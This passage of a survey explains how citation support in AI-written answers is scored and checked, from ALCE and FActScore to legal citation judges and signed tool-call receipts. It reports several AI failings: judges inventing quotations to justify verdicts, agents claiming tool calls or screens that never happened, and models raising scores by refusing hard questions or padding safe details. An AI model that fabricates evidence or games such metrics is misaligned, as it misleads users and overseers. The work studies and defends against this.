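*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, a benchmark that turns this test into a score. It uses a small language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. In the formulas below, φ(p, s) is 1 if that model judges that passage p establishes statement s, and 0 otherwise.

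*Citation recall* is about statements. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, establish it:

φ(c₁ + c₂ + … , s) = 1

Otherwise it scores 0. The recall of an answer is the average over its statements, which are normally its sentences.

*Citation precision* is about citations. A citation c scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if both of these hold:

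φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(all other citations of s, s) = 1

In other words, the passage doesn't establish the statement by itself, and the other passages do so without it.

For example, an answer might state that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. Together, the two pages support the whole sentence, so its recall is 1. Neither page is enough alone, but removing either would leave half of the sentence unsupported, so each citation scores 1 for precision. If the answer also cited a page about repairing bicycles, that citation would score 0 and the overall precision would fall to two-thirds.

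The rule counts a page as irrelevant if it supports only the half about cholesterol and another page already covers the whole sentence, even though a reader might find it useful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their automatic scores matched human judgements 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

A system can also get a good citation score without being very useful. If it returned the top search result and cited it, its score would be almost perfect, because a passage always supports itself. ALCE therefore also scores answers for fluency and correctness.

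### Scoring by detail

A sentence often contains several facts, and an all-or-nothing score can't show that only one of them is wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that sentences by the ChatGPT of the time contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore split each answer into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each. The score of an answer y is:

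f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers. Refusals don't count, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult questions.

Min and colleagues applied this to short biographies and compared them with Wikipedia, regardless of what the model had cited. The same counting works with cited pages. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes *ALiiCE*, a method that calculates citation recall and precision for each atomic claim.

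An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. A coding assistant writes, "Version 2.8.3 came out on 9 March, added `parse_header()` and cut memory use by 40%", and cites the release notes. The notes give that date and mention the new function, but they give no figure for the drop in memory use, so they support two of the three details but not the 40%.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
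| Citation recall, by sentence | 0 |
| Citation precision, by sentence | 0 |
| By sentence, with half a point for partial support | 0.5 |
| By detail | 2/3, or 67% |

(The citation precision is 0 because no citation can score 1 unless the whole sentence has support. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, use the version with half points.)

Recall would be the same if the assistant had invented all three details, so a strict sentence score doesn't distinguish one loose percentage from a complete fabrication. The two units can also rank answers differently. Suppose two answers each have three sentences with three details per sentence, and three of each answer's nine details lack support. Both answers score 67% by detail. By sentence, an answer with one unsupported detail in each sentence scores 0%, while an answer with all three in the same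 sentence scores 67%.

Scoring by detail counts each detail equally, even if the user asked only about memory. The score also depends on how someone splits the sentence. If "there is a version 2.8.3" counts as a separate fact, the assistant's score rises from 67% to 75% with no change to the answer. A model can also raise its average by adding safe details that nobody needs. The list of verdicts is more useful to a reader than the percentage because it shows that the 40% figure is the part to distrust.

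### From search chatbots to deep research

Liu, Zhang and Liang reported the first large audit of this kind in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and 34 people checked the citations. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The standard was strict, since even obvious statements about the world needed a citation.

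Answers that annotators found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some engines copied closely from the pages they cited. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it doesn't always answer the question.

Those engines wrote a few sentences at a time. Deep research agents write reports with many more statements, and nobody can check them by hand on the same scale. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested public search and research systems on 303 questions, with GPT-5 as the judge. For each answer, they recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources supported it, whether cited or not. They then calculated two ratios:

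- citation accuracy = correct citations / all citations
- citation thoroughness = correct citations / all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it

In their illustration, an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, and ten supporting pairs. Its citation accuracy is 4/7 (57%), and its thoroughness is 4/10 (40%).

Among the deep research agents, GPT-5's had the highest citation accuracy at 79.1%, followed by YouChat's at 72.3%, Copilot's at 62.1% and Perplexity's at 58.0%. Gemini's was 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text.

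Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. About 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source, yet 58.0% of its citations, or about three or four per report, were judged correct. The judge's verdicts correlated with human ones at only 0.62 in a check of 100 cases, so small differences between systems mean little.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 newer models on research questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged the last two. The table shows some of the results:

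| Model | Link works | Right subject | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's citations almost always lead to a working page on the right subject, but about half the time the page doesn't support the claims it is cited for. A glance at the page would rarely reveal this.

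When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers think that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

The scoring may explain some of this decline. It tests each citation separately, so the sentence about cycling would fail twice, once for each page, although the two pages together support it. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation was meant only for the last one. Longer searches probably lead to more sentences that combine sources, which these rules would penalise. But a fall to 16.7% seems too large for the scoring to explain fully.

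Other benchmarks give higher figures. Rao and colleagues report that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with search. They warn that such scores overstate reliability if the benchmark doesn't also check whether the cited addresses exist. If 10% of links don't work and the score covers only the rest, a score of 90% means that 81% of all citations support their claims. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues likewise left out the roughly 15% of pages that their software couldn't read.

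Comparisons within one study are much safer than comparisons between studies, because each group has its own rules for splitting text, assigning citations and handling missing pages. The questions have also become harder and the reports longer since 2023, so these numbers don't show that citations have got worse.

### Where support gets lost

A deep research system often consists of several agents. Some search and summarise, others turn the summaries into notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They tested each agent's output against what that agent had received, which shows where a mistake began. They distinguish four kinds:

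- The statement doesn't follow from the agent's input.
- It follows, but only from input that had no citation.
- It follows from cited input, but the agent dropped the citation.
- It has citations, but not all the ones it needs.

In three open-source systems, agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher that summarised all the results of a query together made mistakes in 62.0%. This fits the idea that combining sources is harder than reading one.

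AI-Q's orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached the final report. About 31% of its errors were statements that didn't follow from its input, and the rest were lost or incomplete citations. Many claims that fail a citation test may therefore be based on something the system read. Hirsch and colleagues raised citation recall by 5% by telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it the original snippets instead of rewritten notes.

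Their method assumes that each agent's input is right, so an agent that faithfully repeats an earlier agent's error passes. The same problem affects systems that cite their own notes. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer of scientific papers that keeps a log of what it finds in the manuscript and cites the log in its review. Expert reviewers found that the cited log entries supported 98.3% of its points, but only 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the manuscript, and 84.2% of the points passed both checks.

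A claim can also fail because the checker didn't have the right evidence. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), an audit with a fixed budget left 198 pairings of a claim with its evidence unresolved. GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely and found support for 135 of them. It labelled 35 as having drifted from their evidence and couldn't settle the other 28. A score that treats "not verified" as "unsupported" would have been wrong about two-thirds of these cases. (Human reviewers kept the automatic label in only 14 of 20 selected cases, so the 135 is approximate.)

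### A source that fits but wasn't used

Even a correct verdict of "supported" doesn't show where the system got the claim, because some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards.

Gao and colleagues tested this arrangement as a baseline. ChatGPT answered factual questions without seeing any documents, and a program then attached the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each statement. The answers were nearly as correct as those ChatGPT wrote with five passages in view (38.3% compared with 40.4%). Citation recall was much lower for the answers written without documents, at 26.7% compared with 73.6%. Still, the attached passage supported about a quarter of the statements, though ChatGPT had not seen it when writing them.

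A better search engine could raise that share without the model reading anything more. A system can therefore get a high support score without having looked anything up before it answered.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document was among those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

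Citation recall and precision cover only the second condition. To test the third, a researcher can change the document and run the system again. In the release notes example, the researcher could change the date from 9 March to 12 April. If the assistant still writes 9 March, it probably didn't take the date from the notes, even though its original citation was correct. Another sign of a faithful citation is that adding irrelevant documents doesn't change it.

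Wallat and colleagues used the second of these tests on Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions from Wikipedia passages and cited them. The group then added a short phrase that the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and ran the model again. The phrase alone isn't evidence for anything, so the model shouldn't cite that document for it.

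| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model hadn't cited before | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

(These shares cover only the runs in which the model repeated the original statement, which it did 63% to 70% of the time.)

The model seems to have chosen its citations by matching words. This is plausible because Cohere's procedure had it write an answer without citations first, then a version with them.

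The test measured how often planting a phrase in an already relevant document attracted a citation, which happened up to 57% of the time. The group summarises this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, a stronger claim than the test supports, because ordinary documents don't contain planted phrases. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be much lower, or conceivably higher. The group tested only one model and one set of questions, and it acknowledges that adding text could itself change how the model produces its answer.

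Still, the result shows that a citation can come from a superficial match. Detecting this requires either running the system again with altered documents or having a record of what it read before it wrote.

### Can a language model do the scoring?

Most recent studies use a language model to judge whether a source supports a detail, because human annotators are slow and a study can need many verdicts. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, for example, needed about 80,000. Whether a model's verdicts are good enough depends on what they are used for.

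The largest comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their systems on shared questions. Thakur and colleagues had human judges and GPT-4o rate whether each cited passage gave full, partial or no support to the sentence citing it. Human judges working independently agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. Agreement rose to 72% when other human judges could see GPT-4o's rating first, but some of them may have deferred to it.

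GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges, finding no support in 18% of the 6,742 pairs, while the humans found none in 35%. GPT-4o may not have been wrong, because another person who reassessed 537 pairs to investigate the disagreements agreed with it more than with the original human judges. Cohen's kappa was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the humans, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both values are low, so part of the difficulty is that people don't agree on what partial support means.

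Even so, the human and AI verdicts ranked the competing systems in a similar order. A judge that is too generous to every system can still identify the better one. This doesn't help a person deciding whether to rely on a particular sentence, because an error in a single verdict can't average out.

Later judges did somewhat better. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), GPT-5 Mini reached a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814 on 1,000 human-judged pairs. *GANDR* (2026) compared the verdicts of two law-trained annotators with those of a tool that checks legal answers claim by claim. The annotators questioned 80.2% of the claims the tool flagged, and the tool flagged 87.5% of the claims they questioned.

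These figures come from a sample with an equal number of claims from each of the tool's four verdicts, three of which count as a flag. The rates work out to 77 justified flags out of 96, and 11 questionable claims among the 35 that the tool passed, or nearly a third. The tool therefore missed 11 of the 88 questionable claims, or one in eight. It would miss a larger share in an ordinary answer, where it would presumably pass many more of the claims.

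*LegalCiteTrust* (2026) compared two experts' labels for Chinese legal reports. The experts always agreed on whether a cited law existed, which they could look up in a database, but they sometimes disagreed on whether the report had represented the law faithfully and whether the law applied.

### The right case, the wrong page

Legal citations are a good test for AI judges because lawyers normally give the exact page on which a court made the point. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and corrupted them in three ways:

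- *Wrong case*: a citation from an unrelated document replaced the original.
- *Neighbouring case*: the replacement was another case cited earlier in the same opinion. (The briefs lacked the earlier paragraphs needed for this.)
- *Wrong page*: the case stayed the same and only the page number changed.

The judge received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation gave no page. It had to say whether the citation supported the point and explain why. It never had to search for anything, so any failure was a failure to compare the two texts.

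Verma tested fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases and 74% to 93% of the neighbouring ones. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table shows five of the configurations, with false alarms as the share of original, uncorrupted citations that the judge rejected:

| Judge | Wrong case (opinions) | Neighbouring case (opinions) | Wrong page (opinions) | Wrong page (briefs) | False alarms (opinions) |
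|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 79.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 82.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 82.7% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 64.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 54.0% | 4.1% |

GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, caught the most wrong pages in opinions, but mainly because it rejected citations so readily, including over a third of the valid ones. Opus 4.6 tended to accept citations. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's catch rate from 48.5% to 59.8% in opinions and from 64.0% to 82.0% in briefs, with slightly fewer false alarms.

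Some of the misses may not be mistakes, because a neighbouring page sometimes supports the same point. Verma had three legal analysts label a small sample, and they agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Mislabelled pages make the catch rates somewhat too low, but they can't explain why a judge would miss half of the wrong pages. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, have successors that might do better.

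In one of the misses, a paragraph quoted a court's remark that statements must be analysed in context, and cited page 364 of a 1993 decision about a Trump casino. Verma changed the page number to 371, a page about the competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation. It explained that the page "explicitly says" that one must consider a misrepresentation in its context, but the sentence it put in quotation marks isn't on the page.

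In about two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5 failed to flag a wrong page, its explanation falsely claimed that the page "expressly states" the point, or something similar. The judge had invented a specific detail to justify its verdict on someone else's detail. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably find it more convincing than a plain "yes".

Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation. In 92% of the quotation examples that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page. An ordinary text search could have caught nearly all of those errors, though it would have to allow for the brackets and omissions lawyers use when they quote.

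Verma then told the judges to look for quoted words on the page, to ignore mere similarity of subject, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. Under these stricter instructions, every configuration caught more wrong pages, with gains of 10 to 28 percentage points in opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs. But false alarms also rose in every configuration, by 1 to 25 points.

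What this costs depends on how common errors are. Suppose that a set of court opinions contains 1,000 page citations, 50 of which point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured, the judges would perform as follows:

| Judge and instructions | Wrong pages caught (of 50) | Valid citations rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 26 | 48 |
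| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, normal | 30 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, strict | 37 | 185 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, normal | 30 | 113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, strict | 39 | 346 |

Verma concludes that the strict instructions make models flag more overall without making them more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would catch nine more errors but also raise 233 more false alarms. It seems too harsh for Opus 4.6, which would catch eight more errors and raise nine more false alarms. In opinions, the catch rate rose by more percentage points than the false-alarm rate in 13 of the 14 configurations. But even with strict instructions, Opus would miss nearly half of the wrong pages.

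### Programs that check references

Checking whether a reference is real and accurate seems easier, since it only requires comparing the reference with a database. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well programs and language models do this. Its benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries, mostly for machine learning papers, and covers the title, authors, journal or conference, year and DOI. The checkers don't have to read the cited papers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a source supports a claim.

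The false entries contain 14 types of error, which the group sorted by how much work a person needs to find them. Checking for a DOI that leads nowhere takes one lookup, while spotting a real title with another paper's authors requires comparing several fields. The hardest types to find include a title that differs from a real one by a word or two, and a realistic entry that is entirely invented. Most of the errors are deliberate alterations of real entries, but 108 came from published papers.

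In the main test, language models working from memory caught between 48% and 92% of the false entries and wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the genuine ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance, catching over 90% of the false entries and flagging about 16% of the genuine ones. Swapped authors and slightly altered titles were the hardest errors for almost every model to catch.

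With up to five database searches per entry, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of the false entries but flagged 47.8% of the genuine ones, more than the 41.1% it flagged from memory. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match, which is bound to produce false alarms because every database lacks some real papers.

The best results came from a two-stage arrangement. A program called bibtex-updater first compares each entry with the databases according to fixed rules, and passes it to a language model only if the comparison is inconclusive. With Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage, this caught 99.0% of the false entries and flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. Kim and colleagues wrote bibtex-updater while designing the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper limit and leave it out of their ranking.

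They also argue that false alarms matter more than missed errors in deciding whether a conference can use a checker, because a person has to examine every flag. They take 2% as a realistic share of false references. In 1,000 references, 20 would then be false:

| Checker | False references caught (of 20) | Genuine references flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 4 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 10 | 49 |
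| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 18 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 18 | 688 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 |

Even with the two-stage checker, about two of every three flags would be wrong. If only 0.39% of references were false, the excess that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, about nine in ten flags would be wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to look up a reference, but not nearly enough to accuse an author of inventing it.

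Recent papers cause further false alarms. When the group tested genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, the share that GPT-5.1 flagged from memory rose from 41.1% to 75.9%, apparently because the model flagged papers that weren't in its training data. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which have more recent training data, showed almost no change. They may have learned to be more careful about flagging unfamiliar papers, or their training data may have included these papers.

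Results can also change while the model's name stays the same. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the genuine entries in May 2026 and 15.4% of the same entries in September. It was run through a commercial service, which may have changed between the two tests. A conference that tested a checker in spring could therefore have had about twice as many false alarms by autumn.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a false reference. Four of the error types involve a real paper with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. If a conference treats these as ordinary mistakes, every flag on them counts as a false positive, and bibtex-updater alone does better than the two-stage version. Because Kim and colleagues found no agreement among conferences on this point, they released labels for each error type so that others could recalculate the scores under their own definition.

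## How can each detail be tied to something a tool returned?

To check what an agent opened or ran, a reader usually needs a record that the software around the model made at the time. Engineers have built software that uses such records to insert values into an answer, compare the answer with receipts for the tool calls, or tie each sentence to a source passage and to the run that produced it. All of these methods catch wrong or invented details far more reliably than they catch wrong conclusions.

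### Why the text is not enough

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) proves two theorems about what a supervisor can achieve by reading only a model's answers. In the paper's example, someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if there is no such researcher.

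One theorem concerns a model whose answer depends only on the question. Such a model behaves the same way whether or not the study exists. If honesty means doing the right thing with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the model has to report the conclusion with that probability and also decline with that probability. The two can't add up to more than 1:

2(1 − ε) ≤ 1, so ε ≥ 0.5

In at least one of the two situations, the model therefore does the right thing no more than half the time.

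This is less damaging than it sounds because it assumes the model is identical in both situations. If the study existed, the model might have been trained on text about it, which would make it a different model. A model with search would also get different search results.

The other theorem covers models with search. It assumes that the supervisor can check an answer only if the check takes less than a fixed amount of effort. If checking a made-up conclusion takes more than that, the supervisor sees the same text in both situations and has to give it the same reward. Training on those rewards can't teach the model to answer in one situation and decline in the other. Adding more supervisors doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

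How widely the theorem applies depends on how hard a claim is to check. Looking up a DOI takes seconds, so the theorem has little bearing on invented references unless nobody looks them up. It applies better to "all 147 tests pass", at least for a reader who doesn't have the code or would have to wait an hour for the tests to run. It stops applying once the reader has anything beyond the text, such as a test log or the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

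Text is also more informative than the theorems might suggest. When Mason and Anand asked small models from four families how confident they were, the models' stated confidence was higher for fabrications than for correct answers. In a pair with one of each, the correct answer had the higher confidence only 28% to 36% of the time. Mason and Anand rightly treat this as a failure of self-reported confidence, but a reader could still use the reversed pattern. Always choosing the less confident answer in such a pair would be correct 64% to 72% of the time.

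The models' uncertainty about each word did slightly better, at 76%, but it failed on citations because the models wrote made-up citations with less uncertainty than real ones. For citations, the researchers looked up the cited sources instead.

### Letting software insert the value

A model can't miscopy a value if it writes only a reference to the value and software fills it in. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game, and asked for a summary. The model wrote the name of a field, such as `visitor.city`, in double curly brackets where its value belonged. A parser then replaced the name with the stored value, "Portland", and readers could hover over the word to see which field it came from.

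The inserted value always matches the stored one, but the model can still pick the wrong field. Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 games and found that both models picked the right field more than 99.5% of the time. A simple program that searched finished summaries for matching values was right only 35% to 46% of the time, probably because many fields in a game's statistics hold the same number. Such links are therefore hard to add after a summary is written. In a separate test, the links cut the average time readers needed to verify a text by 20%.

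If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the reader sees the word "undefined". This happened in up to 4% of outputs, depending on the task and model, but it is easy to notice. Other errors are harder to notice, because the model can still type a value directly and the parser doesn't change the surrounding words. Suppose a test log records 139 passes and 8 failures. A coding assistant could write "All", then a pointer to the number of passes, then "tests pass". The software would produce "All 139 tests pass", which is false even though 139 is the correct number of passes.

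In Solatorio's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), the model writes the number, and the display software checks it before the user sees it. The data source returns each value with an identifier, and the model puts its number inside a tag with that identifier. The software compares the tagged number with the source's value, then marks it as verified if they match or adds a warning if they don't. It leaves untagged numbers unmarked. Only the software can add the verified mark, so the model can't produce it by writing a tick or the word "verified".

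In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank's figure for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 was 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69% and received a warning, because the rule in force required an exact match. Other rules allow abbreviations such as "K" for thousand, small differences if the sentence includes a word like "about", or rounding. The rounding rule for d decimal places accepts a written number v if it rounds to the same value as the stored number v\*:

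round_d(v) = round_d(v\*)

Applied to the Philippine figure, the rules give these results:

| Model writes | Exact match | One decimal place | Whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69% | Warning | Verified | Verified |
| 5.7% | Warning | Verified | Verified |
| 6% | Warning | Warning | Verified |
| 6.4% | Warning | Warning | Verified |

The last row shows a flaw in the formula. Growth of 6.4% is wrong, but 6.4 and the stored 5.69 both round to 6, so the whole-number rule would show it to the reader as verified. Rounding the stored number to as many decimal places as the model wrote would be safer. This would accept 5.69%, 5.7% and 6%, and reject 6.4%.

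A verified mark means only that the number matches a stored value. If the model attached the 2023 identifier and the 2023 figure to a sentence about 2024, the number would still pass. The method doesn't yet cover numbers the model calculates from others, such as ratios. It also depends on the model adding the tags, and Solatorio describes the tagging rate in early experiments only as reasonable.

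### Quotations that the model doesn't retype

Models often change a quotation when they retype it. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, had six models answer 67 veterinary questions from supplied articles and quote the supporting passages with line numbers:

| Model | Quotation is word for word on the cited lines | Quotation is in the source, at least as a faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
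| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 85.5% |

Most of the mismatches were small. GPT-5.4, for instance, often shortened passages with an ellipsis. Only Mistral Small made up a large share of its quotations, at more than 14%. An AI classifier sorted the mismatches, and it agreed with the researchers on 89 of the 100 they checked. Still, a reader who takes a paraphrase for a quotation is misled about the source's exact wording, which matters in a contract or a drug label.

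Software can prevent this by copying the passage from the document. Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern as Deterministic Quoting, and notes that it takes considerable work to build. Anthropic's *Citations* feature now does much of that work for developers. It splits a document into sentences, and the model writes a short code for the sentences it cites. Software then turns the code into the quoted text and its location, given as a character range for plain text files and a page range for PDFs.

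Anthropic guarantees that these citations point to a real place in the supplied documents, so the citation itself can't contain a made-up quotation or a nonexistent page. The cited passage may still not support the claim.

Even so, a correct location can reach the reader as a wrong page number. The feature numbers PDF pages from 1, so page 3 of the file may be page 861 of the journal. The range also ends one page after the passage does, so a quotation on page 5 has a start of 5 and an end of 6. A developer who prints this as "pages 5–6" would introduce an error that the model didn't make.

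Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) go further in *ACL-Verbatim*, answering questions about research papers entirely with passages from those papers. They call the result hallucination-free, which is fair in the sense that every word comes from a real paper. But an answer made up only of genuine quotations can still leave out an important sentence. Their best model scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of its selected words that human experts had also selected with the share of the experts' words that it found.

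### Receipts for tool calls

A receipt records that a tool ran and what it returned. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS, in which the software that runs the tools makes a receipt for every call. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, which it can then cite. Basu's example is a search for emails from Alice:

| Field | Content | Use |
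|---|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier | Lets a claim refer to this call |
| `tool_name` | `email_search` | Identifies the tool that ran |
| `input_hash` | Hash of the request | Fixes what the agent asked for |
| `output_hash` | Hash of the raw output | Reveals later changes to the output |
| `result_count` | 3 | Exposes a wrong total |
| `facts` | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | Exposes wrong names, dates or prices |
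| `timestamp_ms` | Time of the call | Shows whether the call came before or after another |
| `duration_ms` | 150 | Gives the running time in milliseconds |
| `signature` | Keyed hash of five of the fields above | Exposes forged receipts |

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives it too. Since anyone can calculate an ordinary hash, the signature also uses a secret key that the model has no access to:

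signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, secret key)

The signature won't match if the model invents a receipt or if someone changes the tool's name or the time on a real one.

Basu's signature formula doesn't include `result_count` or `facts`. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature, although Basu writes that this change would invalidate it too. The signed hash of the output offers some protection, because anyone who still has the output can confirm that it is genuine and recount the results. Signing the whole receipt would be simpler.

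NabaOS sorts the claims in an answer into six types, which Basu adapted from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy and its theory of how people come to know things. The model labels its own claims, and the software applies a different check to each type. In the parser example from the start, they could look like this:

| Type of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "147 tests passed" | Compare the claim with the receipt |
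| Inference | "The crash comes from `parse_header()`" | Confirm that the premises appear in a receipt |
| Comparison | "This is the same bug as last month's" | Check that the comparison is valid |
| External source | "The release notes mention the change" | Confirm that the agent fetched the page |
| Absence | "No other file calls this function" | Confirm that the search returned nothing |
| No evidence | "Version 2.8.3 introduced the bug", with no lookup | Flag the claim |

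Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an error that Basu had inserted:

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a name or price | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
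| An inference presented as a direct observation | 82.3% |
| A web address that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers and took about 12 milliseconds per answer. The figure for web addresses doesn't measure how well receipts work, because the system found those errors by fetching each page again. It fetches pages again when an outside agent has made its own tool calls and there are no receipts to check.

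Basu gives an overall rate of 91%, but with 200 errors of each type, it should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87%. A rate of 94.2% would mean 188.4 out of 200 errors, so the rates must either be averages over several runs or contain mistakes. Looking up a receipt that doesn't exist also ought to expose every invented tool call, not 94% of them. The results suggest that receipts work well for this purpose, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

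The inserted errors were also simple, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". It would be harder to catch the error of the booking agent that clicked a Pay button and then described a confirmation dialog it had never seen. A receipt for the click would be genuine, so the software would have to detect that the sentence describes a later screen, for which there is no receipt.

The labels are another weak point. Claude models supplied them about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open models 85%. NabaOS treats an answer without labels as having no evidence. It can find invented receipts and wrong counts without labels, but if a model labels its guess about the crash as direct tool output, the software can check the guess only by roughly comparing it with the receipt.

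### When a call fails

A receipt also has to show whether the call succeeded. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and signs a receipt for each call. The program runs as a separate process so that the agent and the tools can't use its signing key. It records whether a call succeeded, returned an error, failed a check before it ran, or ended because the tool crashed. Only a receipt for a successful call can support a claim that something is done.

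The program then reads the agent's reply, looks for sentences that claim a completed action, and compares them with the receipts. In a test with 60 live replies, many involving deliberately caused failures, it caught 25 of the 26 that made an unsupported claim. It also flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable replies, or 38%.

Seven of those false alarms came from honest reports of the form "attempted X, but failed". The program had split each sentence at the comma and did not detect that the second half reported a failure. Maxwell accepts frequent false alarms because each leads to only one retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. But if the program keeps rejecting honest reports of failure, the retry may well produce a reply that leaves the failure out.

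### Binding a claim to its run

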